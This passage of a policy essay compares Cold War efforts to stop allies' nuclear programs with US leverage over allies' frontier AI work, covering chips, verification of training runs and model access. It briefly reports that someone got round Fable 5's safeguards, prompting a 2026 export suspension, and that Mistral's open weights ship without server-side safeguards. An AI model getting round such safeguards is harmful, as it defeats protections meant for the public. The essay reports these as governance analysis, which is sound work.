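The agreement depended on an alliance that was about to collapse. North Korea put off the inspections required by the treaty until 1992, and the Soviet reactors never arrived. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, came to Pyongyang to explain that Moscow was about to recognise South Korea. According to Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, his hosts warned that North Korea would then have to provide its own weapons in place of those it had relied on the alliance for. North Korea may already have been working on a bomb, so Soviet recognition of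 Seoul may not fully explain its weapons program. But the end of the Soviet bloc removed the one government that had both a reason to stop North Korea and something valuable to offer it.

### What the superpowers did together

By the mid-1960s each superpower had a nuclear-armed ally that often ignored its advice. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that new nuclear powers had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, which brought Washington and Moscow together and made them more willing to accept the burdens of stopping others.

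Their theory assumes that most states would rather go without a bomb if their neighbours do too. These states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily as long as they trust it to restrain others. A few states want a bomb whatever their neighbours do, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Neither superpower wants to do this alone, because its rival could leave it to do the work or offer the punished state a better deal. Joint enforcement solves that problem, but the superpowers can sustain it only if few states need coercing.

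The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2010) explains the shared interest similarly. Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and each protected many states without one. Such a state could do without nuclear weapons if it was sure its protector would defend it against the other superpower. The guarantees inside each bloc therefore made the treaty between the blocs easier to accept.

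Nuti is not persuaded that unruly allies led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate on nuclear weapons. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that relations changed because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. Once a war in Europe could destroy the United States, sharing nuclear weapons with allies looked much more dangerous. He sees the two governments' cooperation as part of a wider effort to avoid war. The German evidence supports him, since Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed the Multilateral Force, and Washington let that plan lapse before the two sides submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

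Cooperation continued after the treaty. Potter and Bidgood report in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that the two governments shared sensitive intelligence, worked out export rules and met regularly to discuss cases that worried either of them. Other governments complained of "superpower collusion". In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from several governments persuaded South Africa to abandon the test. The superpowers had helped stop a test that might have alarmed every other government in Africa, but neither had enough influence over South Africa to end the program, and it secretly built six bombs. South Africa dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and white-minority rule was giving way.

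Cooperation on exports probably had more lasting effects. After India's nuclear test, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the London talks on export rules, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, the group began to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only those it had imported. By then Romania could not find the foreign help it needed to turn its laboratory into a full reprocessing plant. Its new government dropped the project, though the overthrow of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu explains that decision at least as well as the lack of foreign help.

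American pressure on South Korea, France and Canada was the main constraint on Seoul's nuclear program. Gheorghe credits the suppliers' group with constraining South Korea as well, but the group's part appears smaller in the diplomatic record, because it adopted its guidelines only in January 1976, the month Seoul cancelled the French plant.

Discipline within a bloc and cooperation between blocs restrained nuclear programs in different ways. Discipline ended programs in South Korea and Taiwan, where the United States knew its ally well and supplied much of what it needed. Cooperation on suppliers' rules made it less likely that another state would provide a reactor or plant that the bloc leader had refused. Discipline failed in Romania without that cooperation. In South Africa, nobody had much leverage, so cooperation achieved little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have mattered most for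 the many states that never began a program, but that effect is the hardest to measure.

### The number of great powers and how much they compete

Gheorghe expects controls on nuclear exports to work best with one great power, less well with two and worst with several. A single great power has no rival to undercut its controls, while several must agree on every rule and punishment, and each may hope that another will do the enforcing. She counts only one new nuclear power between 1991 and 2014, when the United States had no equal, and South Africa completed its disarmament in the same period.

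The intensity of competition matters as much in her theory. She expects controls to be weaker between two bitter rivals than among several great powers that get on fairly well. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one great power willing to sell is enough to defeat the controls. If each of two rivals has a 50 percent chance of selling to a particular buyer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. With five great powers that each have a 10 percent chance, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With two powers at 10 percent each, it is 19 percent.

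The calculation assumes that each power decides independently. That is unlikely, since one sale often gives the others an excuse to sell. The assumption makes bitter rivalry look less harmful than it is, because a government that expects its rival to sell has a reason to sell first.

The political scientist Julia Macdonald, who reviewed the same articles as Brands and Nuti, points out that Coe and Vaynman's model covers only two superpowers. She asks whether a rising China would want to cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. China's record so far is mixed. It joined the NPT in 1992 and the suppliers' group in 2004, but it has sold reactors to Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, and other members consider those sales a breach of the group's rules. China has also opposed India's membership of the group, which Washington and Moscow supported. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects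 and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, expects an arms race between the United States, China and Russia to weaken the nonproliferation system further, but argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons still serves all three countries' interests.

Restraint can also happen outside any bloc. In the appendix to their article, Monteiro and Debs treat Argentina's nuclear program as a search for independence, because they can find no enemy for it to deter. American laws of the late 1970s cut off Argentina's supply of enriched uranium, and it started a secret enrichment plant in response. American pressure also pushed Argentina closer to Brazil, its supposed rival. From 1987 the two presidents visited each other's previously restricted nuclear sites, and in 1990 they agreed to renounce nuclear tests and draw up a system of mutual inspection. New governments that wanted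 better relations with Washington helped, but neither country had a protector to threaten or reassure it.

### As American guarantees weaken

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea said that his country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew worse. According to *South Korea's Nuclear Flirtations Highlight the Growing Risks of Allied Proliferation* (Brewer and Dalton, 2023), no South Korean president had spoken so explicitly about it, and around 70 percent of the public supported a South Korean bomb. Saying yes in a poll has no consequences for the respondent, but a government that went ahead would face automatic American sanctions, lose foreign cooperation on nuclear energy and probably suffer economic retaliation from China.

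Yoon soon withdrew the remark. In return, the United States agreed in the Washington Declaration of April 2023 to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group with South Korea to discuss planning for a nuclear crisis. It also promised more visible deployments of its nuclear forces, and that July an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan, the first to do so in about forty years. South Korea repeated its commitment to the NPT.

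The bargain resembles the NATO planning group of 1966, because the ally receives information and a voice while the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It also shows that an ally can gain by talking about building a bomb. Lanoszka doubted that many allies bluff to win such gains, and Yoon may not have been bluffing, but other governments can see that the bargain followed his remarks.

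The next American president, Donald Trump, offered much more. In October 2025 he announced his approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines, which President Lee Jae-myung had argued would help track North Korean and Chinese submarines. In a joint statement in November, the United States promised to work with Seoul on finding fuel for them. It also supported a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes, within the limits of American law and the two countries' nuclear agreement. South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States.

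In the statement, Washington accepts in principle that South Korea may have the technology it refused to let Seoul own in 1975, even under American inspection. The two governments must still negotiate the details, and any plant would need American consent. A submarine program adds a difficulty, because the standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while using it for naval propulsion.

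The deal supports the argument that rivalry makes leaders lenient, because the United States wants South Korean ships and money for its competition with China. The deal might also strengthen restraint if Seoul values the new cooperation enough to fear losing it. Which effect is greater will depend on whether Washington would take back the fuel and technology if South Korean scientists went further. The American *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026 said that South Korea could take primary responsibility for deterring the North with more limited American support. That raises *a*, the chance that the leader leaves even if the ally behaves, and so reduces what the ally can lose by misbehaving.

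Dalton considers it "wishful thinking" to suppose that nuclear weapons would solve these allies' security problems. Writing in 2026, he links the renewed interest in them to the United States' more transactional relations with its allies. In their earlier article, he and Brewer advised Washington against "maximum pressure" on friendly governments, because it could make them want the bomb more. They preferred closer military planning and regular reminders that American protection depends on an ally not seeking the bomb.

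European governments have another possible protector. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, said that Germany should discuss nuclear protection with Britain and France. The next month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate on whether the French arsenal could protect other European countries. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, although each would decide for itself whether to use them. In March 2026 Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and involve European partners more closely in its nuclear exercises. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

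France built its bomb against American advice, and that bomb now gives Germany an alternative to building its own. A second protector makes an ally less afraid of abandonment, but it also weakens the first protector's threats. Saudi Arabia may also be gaining a second protector. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, whose officials left it unclear whether the promise included nuclear weapons.

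## How an ally's AI program differs from a nuclear weapons program

An ally that wants to train a very large AI model has few alternative suppliers, whereas Germany might turn to France for nuclear protection. Outside China, American companies design nearly all the chips the ally would need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. This seems to give Washington more leverage than it had over South Korea's plutonium plant, but the leverage is harder to use because an AI program earns money, runs in ordinary data centres and produces something that anyone can copy.

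Every term of the stopping rule changes when the program is an AI model instead of a plant for separating plutonium.

| Term | South Korea's plant, 1975 | An ally's frontier AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened loss (*L*) | Reactor credits, fuel and, in the end, the wider alliance | New chips, rented computing and access to American models |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | Nearly certain for the French contract, lower for secret work | Nearly certain for a very large training run, low for copied or altered models |
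| Chance of punishment (*c*) | Low until Washington made its threat explicit | Uncertain, since a cut-off also costs American companies sales |
| Value of the program (*V*) | A deterrent in case the Americans left | Income, military uses and independence from foreign suppliers |
| Offer for stopping (*G*) | Reactors and fuel, and later a promise to keep troops | Access to the leader's models, or a place in a joint project |
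| What the ally must stop | One plant | Hard to specify, because the same machines do ordinary work |

### Which allies could build one

By December 2026 several allies had large AI programs, but none had a model that matched the best American ones.

France comes closest. In October 2026 its leading developer, Mistral, released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Mistral reports training it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Gerke judges that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, are still well ahead in software work. Chinese open-weight models also rank above Large 4 on a widely used index of general ability, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September.

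South Korea's government runs a contest to produce a national model, and it requires the entrants to train their models from scratch. In August 2026 the science ministry cut the field from five teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It dropped a start-up, Motif, whose model had done better on international benchmarks than any other from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). State support includes about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. SK Telecom's entry has 688 billion parameters, and a head of LG's laboratory said that LG would have to build much larger models to compete with the frontier (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). The ministry will choose two finalists early in 2027 and also plans a model that ranks among the best in the world (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모'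 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

Britain hosts one of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. The country's main public AI supercomputer, in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Japanese companies such as SoftBank and Preferred Networks train their own language models, and since 2024 the Japanese government has helped developers pay for computing time.

The Gulf states have the opposite problem, with money and electricity but few developers of their own. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 130 times the number Mistral says it used for Large 4. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that without adequate safeguards such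 countries could overtake the United States in compute. An Abu Dhabi research institute has already published the Falcon series of open-weight models.

Other allies are much further behind in hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford University initiative on AI governance, compared known AI data centres in October 2025. The United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members 79,000 between them, about a fourteenth of the American total.

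### Chips, machines and services

The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists goods that have both civilian and weapons uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), and those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. These chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made, so controls on them could leave the rest of the electronics trade alone.

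Pakistan could buy its centrifuge parts piecemeal because many companies made them. An ally could hardly collect tens of thousands of AI chips that way, although smugglers have brought some into China.

The United States controls only part of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Washington would have to persuade the Dutch and South Korean governments to join any cut-off, as it had to persuade France and Canada in 1975. If it wanted to restrain South Korea or the Netherlands, that ally could withhold its own exports in return. Waltz thought a superpower could safely punish its allies because it needed none of them very much, but that is no longer quite true in the chip trade.

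A second weakness is that chips already delivered keep working. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so Washington could threaten to withhold the next shipment. Belfield argues that chips are nonetheless hard to stockpile, because each new generation makes the last one uncompetitive within years or even months. That is true for a company that wants to lead, but an ally content to run a dangerous model one generation behind the leaders can keep using its old chips.

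Suppose, with invented numbers, that new American chips are worth 10 a year to an ally over four years, or 40 in all, and that the ally has just received enough for the first two years. If the United States then cut off supply, the ally would lose 20. If Chinese chips could replace half of the missing ones, the loss would fall to 10, a quarter of the 40 that the threat first seemed to put at risk.

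Belfield describes a technical remedy in which manufacturers would add a second processor to each chip, and the chip would slow down or stop unless that processor regularly received signed permission from another party. Delivered chips would then be more like reactor fuel, which runs out. But the leader could also switch off computing that the ally's banks and hospitals use, and an ally that knew this would have a stronger reason to look for other chips.

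Rented computing is easier to withdraw than chips the ally owns. For that reason, Abecassis and colleagues advise governments to minimise their use of foreign-owned data centres, though they accept renting as a way to start. Access to a model through its developer's servers is even easier to end. In June 2026 the American government ended foreign access to two models within hours.

Chinese chips and open-weight models now give allies an alternative to American supply, as French reactors did for Seoul. China was investing close to $100 billion in its chip industry through one state fund when Egan wrote. Belfield judged in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, so Chinese chips may still be a poor alternative. Relying on them would also give Beijing leverage over the ally, a drawback that buying French reactors did not have.

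A supplier cannot take back an open-weight model once an ally has downloaded it, so the model is a more secure alternative than a reactor that needs French fuel and spare parts. Some governments still do not regard such models as a full substitute for their own. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that in January 2026 South Korea's ministry removed Naver Cloud, once a favourite, from its contest because the company had built its entry by fine-tuning existing foreign models. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training for a particular purpose.

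### What outsiders can see

A leader could easily learn that these programs exist. The South Korean ministry announces its results, and Mistral publishes technical descriptions of its models. Very large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Training takes months, occupies a large part of a company's machines, and happens once or twice a year at only a few companies.

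He proposes several ways to check what governments and companies report. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. A chip's response time could also show whether it was where its owner claimed. Neither check would reveal what the chip was calculating, which matters to companies worried about trade secrets.

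*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states could track and withhold. The comparison works for chips, which are physical objects that have to be shipped, but not for models. A nuclear inspector in Taiwan could detect a missing rod by counting the rods in the cooling pond. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector cannot detect the copying by counting.

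Several other routes to a capable model are nearly as hard to see. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, according to research that Egan cites, so a developer can improve a model without buying anything. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, at a fraction of the original cost. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or otherwise. DeepSeek's R1 model appeared a little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. Further training can also change a finished model quickly. Mistral attributed the gains between the preview and final versions of Large 4 to three extra weeks of training.

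Running a model takes far fewer processors than training it. Mistral's examples all run Large 4 on eight processors, which would fit in a cupboard. By the time a model is running, the work comparable to the visible part of a nuclear program is over.

The Naver case suggests that experts can sometimes recognise a modified foreign model. But Naver had submitted its work for examination while competing for public money, and a developer with something to hide would not volunteer its model. The reviewers were also checking where the model came from, which is easier to determine than whether it was dangerous.

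Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Abecassis and colleagues want training to be spread this way because linking data centres across borders would let several governments pool them. If the technique works well, it will also help anyone who wants to avoid satellite detection by using many small sites instead of one large one.

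### No equivalent of the reprocessing plant

When Washington objected to the French plant in 1975, both sides knew what such a plant was and could agree on whether one existed. An AI data centre is a less distinct target, because the same machines can train a dangerous model one month and serve a bank's customers the next. A leader that demanded the closure of these data centres would be asking the ally to give up much of its digital economy.

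Regulators in the United States and Europe have used the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for danger. When Belfield wrote, the common threshold was 10²⁶ operations, above which developers faced more government scrutiny. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run, and its link to danger weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes a quarter of that after sixteen months, and an equally capable model falls below the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the newest systems, which would exempt even more models with older abilities.

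Under Belfield's larger proposal, a leader would judge an ally's government rather than its machines. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would let states export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI an international agency had certified. The leader would check whether the ally inspects its own developers properly, and a government that refused could lose its chips until it complied. Belfield concedes that the agreement would draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous ability and states that are not. South Korea's acting foreign minister made a similar complaint about Japan's plant in 1975. Certification would also depend on judgments about safeguards, which people who know the technology well disagree about.

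Judgments of Mistral's Large 4 could differ widely. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests, the best figure it measured among open models, but News.at points out that all the test results come from the company. Gerke reports that Large 4 refuses legitimate security work less often than closed American models do, which would help someone studying a new virus. Mistral also admits that the model could make real attacks easier. The weights do not include the safeguards on Mistral's servers, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere has to build new ones. A critic could call the release reckless for that reason, and a defender could answer that European companies need the tool to protect themselves. American officials would have to choose between these views while American companies sell closed models that compete with Large 4.

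Once an open-weight model is public, outsiders can test it as much as they like, but it is too late for the bloc leader to ask the ally to withhold it.

### What the ally gains, and what the leader can offer

Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb mainly because he feared the Americans would leave. An ally wants an AI industry for more ordinary reasons: to sell services, make its firms more productive and equip its armed forces. Abecassis and colleagues add a reason closer to Park's. They argue that a state without its own frontier models must either buy foreign ones, risking restrictions, data theft and worse terms of trade, or use them sparingly and fall behind. They call these dangers dependency and weakness.

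More people gain from an AI program than gained from the 890 Project, which employed a small number of scientists under Park's direct authority. A government that gave up frontier AI would face objections from its companies, investors and universities, and could not keep the decision quiet. An AI program is also easier to reshape, because the bloc leader needs the ally only to add safeguards, not to give up AI. The ally may lose much less of what it values by adding safeguards than by giving up the program.

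The leader would naturally offer access to its own models in return for an ally's restraint. Egan recommends that Washington give partners useful AI applications so that they have less demand for their own frontier computing. Good access would make a Korean frontier model less necessary, much as an American guarantee was meant to make a Korean bomb unnecessary. Access is easier to verify than a guarantee because the ally uses it every day, whereas nobody can test a promise to fight a nuclear war, but the ally will also notice quickly when access stops.

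On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying meant disabling both models for all its customers. The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan or Italy, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, earlier American controls had covered chips and the tools for making them but had left foreigners free to use the models.

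The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the flaw too narrow to justify recalling the model. Officials and company executives reached a settlement in eighteen days, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Allies therefore learned little about which safeguards Washington considers adequate. The more powerful Mythos 5 came back only for selected organisations in the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted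 After White House Talks* (2026).

The order damages the offer most because no ally had done anything to prompt it. In the notation used for West Germany, *a* is the chance that an ally loses the leader's support if it behaves, and *b* is the chance if it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 40, that *b* is 0.5, and that before June the ally put *a* at 0.05. Defying the leader would then reduce the expected value of its access by (0.5 − 0.05) × 40 = 18. If the order persuades the ally that *a* is 0.3, defiance reduces it by only (0.5 − 0.3) × 40 = 8. Access is as valuable as before, but behaving well does less to protect it.

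The episode probably also made allied programs more valuable. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian technology report, links it to greater demand for European models outside American export control. The News International reported within a week that French and German intelligence agencies were partnering with European companies. Some of that demand was older, since Egan had described close allies asking for non-American computing in 2025. American troop withdrawals similarly made a nuclear weapons program more valuable to Seoul, but the danger there took years to develop.

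The evidence on the leader's credibility, *c*, is mixed. Washington showed it would cut off its closest partners at a day's notice, which makes a later threat easier to believe. But it gave way, or declared itself satisfied, within three weeks, while critics complained that the shutdown was helping Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners and said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A cut-off long enough to change an ally's policy would cost American companies far more than this one did, and they would lobby against it.

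### Building one together

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized countries build frontier models jointly instead of choosing between dependency and weakness. They call these countries "bridge powers", meaning states that have their own talent, data and computing but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, is a co-author, and the group works at institutions from Canada to South Korea.

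They compare four strategies. A country can buy access to closed foreign models, which is cheap but leaves it at risk of being cut off. It can adopt open-weight models, which lag behind and may disappear if governments decide they are too dangerous to release. It can back a national champion, which is expensive and tends to duplicate what its neighbours are doing. Or it can join other countries and share the cost, which in their view is the only way to reach the frontier while preserving independence. Their case against open models is the weakest, because they put the lag at more than six months in one passage and at about three months for some models in another.

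The costs explain why allies want to pool resources. One paper projects that in 2027 the most expensive training run would cost $2.8 billion and the largest computing cluster $10.8 billion. Mistral's investment of €3 billion, about $3.3 billion, would cover such a run but less than a third of such a cluster. The paper cautions that its projections rest on past trends, and other forecasts were much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

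The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would hold about as many chips as the United Arab Emirates may import in one year. By one count, 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

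A partnership would free its members from American models but leave them dependent on American chips. According to the paper's notes, sufficient computing power means, in practice, graphics processors that American companies produce. The United States would therefore keep its strongest lever, which would now apply to several allies at once. Using it would be harder, though, because Washington would have to quarrel with all of them together.

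The project might also restrain its own members. The proposal calls for a commitment to responsible development and argues that partners with different interests would find it harder to withhold a model from others. By the same reasoning, a cautious member could object to a risky release if the rules gave it a vote. But the proposal also calls for streamlined decisions so that the project can move quickly, which may leave less room for such objections. West Germany's joint nuclear project with France and Italy stopped when de Gaulle withdrew, and a joint AI project could end the same way.

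Belfield prefers a public-private project led by the United States, which allies would join as partners, mainly to get access to chips. The proposal resembles the Multilateral Force, which offered West Germany a share in nuclear weapons so that it would not want its own. Frontier training would take place at a few well-guarded sites where the United States could see it, which would remove much of the detection problem. The allies would have to trust that Washington would not shut them out, and that is harder to ask of them after June 2026 than it was when Belfield wrote.

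### Fourteen months

In November 1974, Kissinger received the report about Park's order to build atomic bombs. Seoul gave up the French plant fourteen months later, in January 1976. That was fast enough because Saint-Gobain had not yet built anything. AI developers move faster. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and had replaced it by June. South Korea's contest will go from its first elimination to its final selection in about a year.

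Inspections take even longer to arrange. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The only American measure in these cases that kept pace with the industry was the order to Anthropic, which took effect the same day because it needed only the company's agreement. Persuading an ally to stop takes months, so a leader in a hurry would be tempted to deny supplies instead.

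Delay in negotiations also puts an ally further behind if it is trying to catch the leading AI developers, but makes it cheaper to build a model with only last year's dangerous ability. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after fourteen months an ally needs only about 30 percent of what it first needed to build the model that worried Washington. Over the same period, the cost of the leading training run, which Abecassis and colleagues expect to multiply by 2.4 each year, rises to about 2.8 times its starting level.

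The argument that American leverage is stronger over AI than it was over nuclear programs therefore depends on whether reckless AI work requires frontier systems. If the worst dangers come only from the newest and largest systems, the United States controls a scarce input, can see the work under way, and has far more computing power than its allies. The best testimony for this view came from DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

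If the abilities of older AI models are dangerous enough to matter, a bloc leader has less leverage over an ally than it had in 1975. The ally already owns chips that can run such a model, and it can download one from China or France without breaking any agreed rule. Criminals might also steal one, because in 2024 no AI company met the security level that the research organisation RAND says would probably stop a criminal syndicate. The leader would have to persuade the ally to guard a model that the ally's rivals already had.

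The danger probably moves between these cases, because a new ability appears first at the frontier, where few can build it, and then spreads. The bloc leader therefore has the most influence in the months before an ally's model becomes public. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October, promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, and did so on the 29th. That would have given the United States 23 days to object.

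## What the United States has demanded of allies in return for AI chips and models

Since 2022 the United States has often used its control over AI chips to win concessions from friendly governments. It has mostly wanted help keeping technology from China, whereas in the nuclear cases it wanted South Korea and Taiwan to end their own weapons programs. American officials have also asked allies to guard chips and model weights against theft and to buy American products. They have said very little about how carefully allies train their own models.

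### Machines for making chips

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued its main controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment (BIS 2023). These rules stopped American companies from selling certain machines to China, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell theirs. Washington therefore had to persuade two allied governments to give up sales by some of their most valuable companies.

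The United States had done something similar in the Cold War. In 1949 it and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The committee had no treaty and needed unanimity. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, under which a country that shipped banned goods could lose American aid. Presidents regularly made exceptions, as Reagan later did for Pakistan.

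American pressure worked better when officials could point to a particular sale. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, Japan tightened its export law, and Congress banned imports from the two firms for three years. Pressure failed when Washington tried to impose American law on European companies. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade them to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy supported their companies in honouring the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the ban that November. COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, closed in 1994.

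To restrict sales of chipmaking machines, Washington combined an agreement like COCOM's with the threat of direct American control. It reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese in January 2023, but the three governments have never published the text. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. In October the bureau extended American rules to some older ASML machines on the grounds that they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines. In its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries that had adopted similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

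An ally could therefore keep control of its own licences by writing the rules that Washington wanted. These terms were milder than those Reagan offered in 1982, which may be why the arrangement lasted. Chinese companies stocked up on the machines that the controls still let them buy, and in several quarters of 2023 and 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

### Three tiers of countries

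The Biden administration next tried to set terms for almost every country at once. Shortly before, a Carnegie Endowment article sorted the American debate into three strategies. Supporters of control wanted to keep the best chips and models among a few close allies. Supporters of diffusion wanted to sell them widely before Chinese companies could fill the market. Supporters of leverage wanted to trade them for concessions, which some hoped would include international safety standards.

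The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule published on 13 January 2025, tightened controls on chips, added controls on the weights of closed models, required licences for exports to most countries, and set security standards for companies that wanted the most advanced technology (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The rule put countries in three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most of the rest, including Israel and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. A government in this middle tier could double its cap by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Companies could earn larger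 allowances by meeting American standards for cybersecurity, site security and staff vetting.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies produced with American chips. On paper, the rule came closer than any other American measure to governing an ally's own AI program. But it exempted open-weight models, and it controlled only where weights could go, leaving developers free to train and test their models as they liked.

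One argument for the caps did concern safety. The Carnegie article reports a fear that more competitors at the frontier would leave every developer less room for testing and safeguards, and that the race would therefore be less dangerous if fewer countries had large computing clusters. A cap is a crude way to do this, because it treats careful and careless laboratories in the same country alike. It would also have left room for dangerous work. Fifty thousand chips is about thirteen times the number Mistral says it used for Large 4, although newer chips would have counted more heavily against the cap.

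The caps never took effect. The rule's main requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but that month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The firm's later alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. The administration promised a replacement but did not formally remove the old rule until November 2026.

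### Chips for the Gulf

The United States made individual deals with the Gulf states. The first came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with the Biden administration's approval. G42 had agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Microsoft also announced a binding assurance to the U.S. and Emirati governments that the partners would develop AI securely and responsibly. The companies have not published its full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have changed how G42 trained a model.

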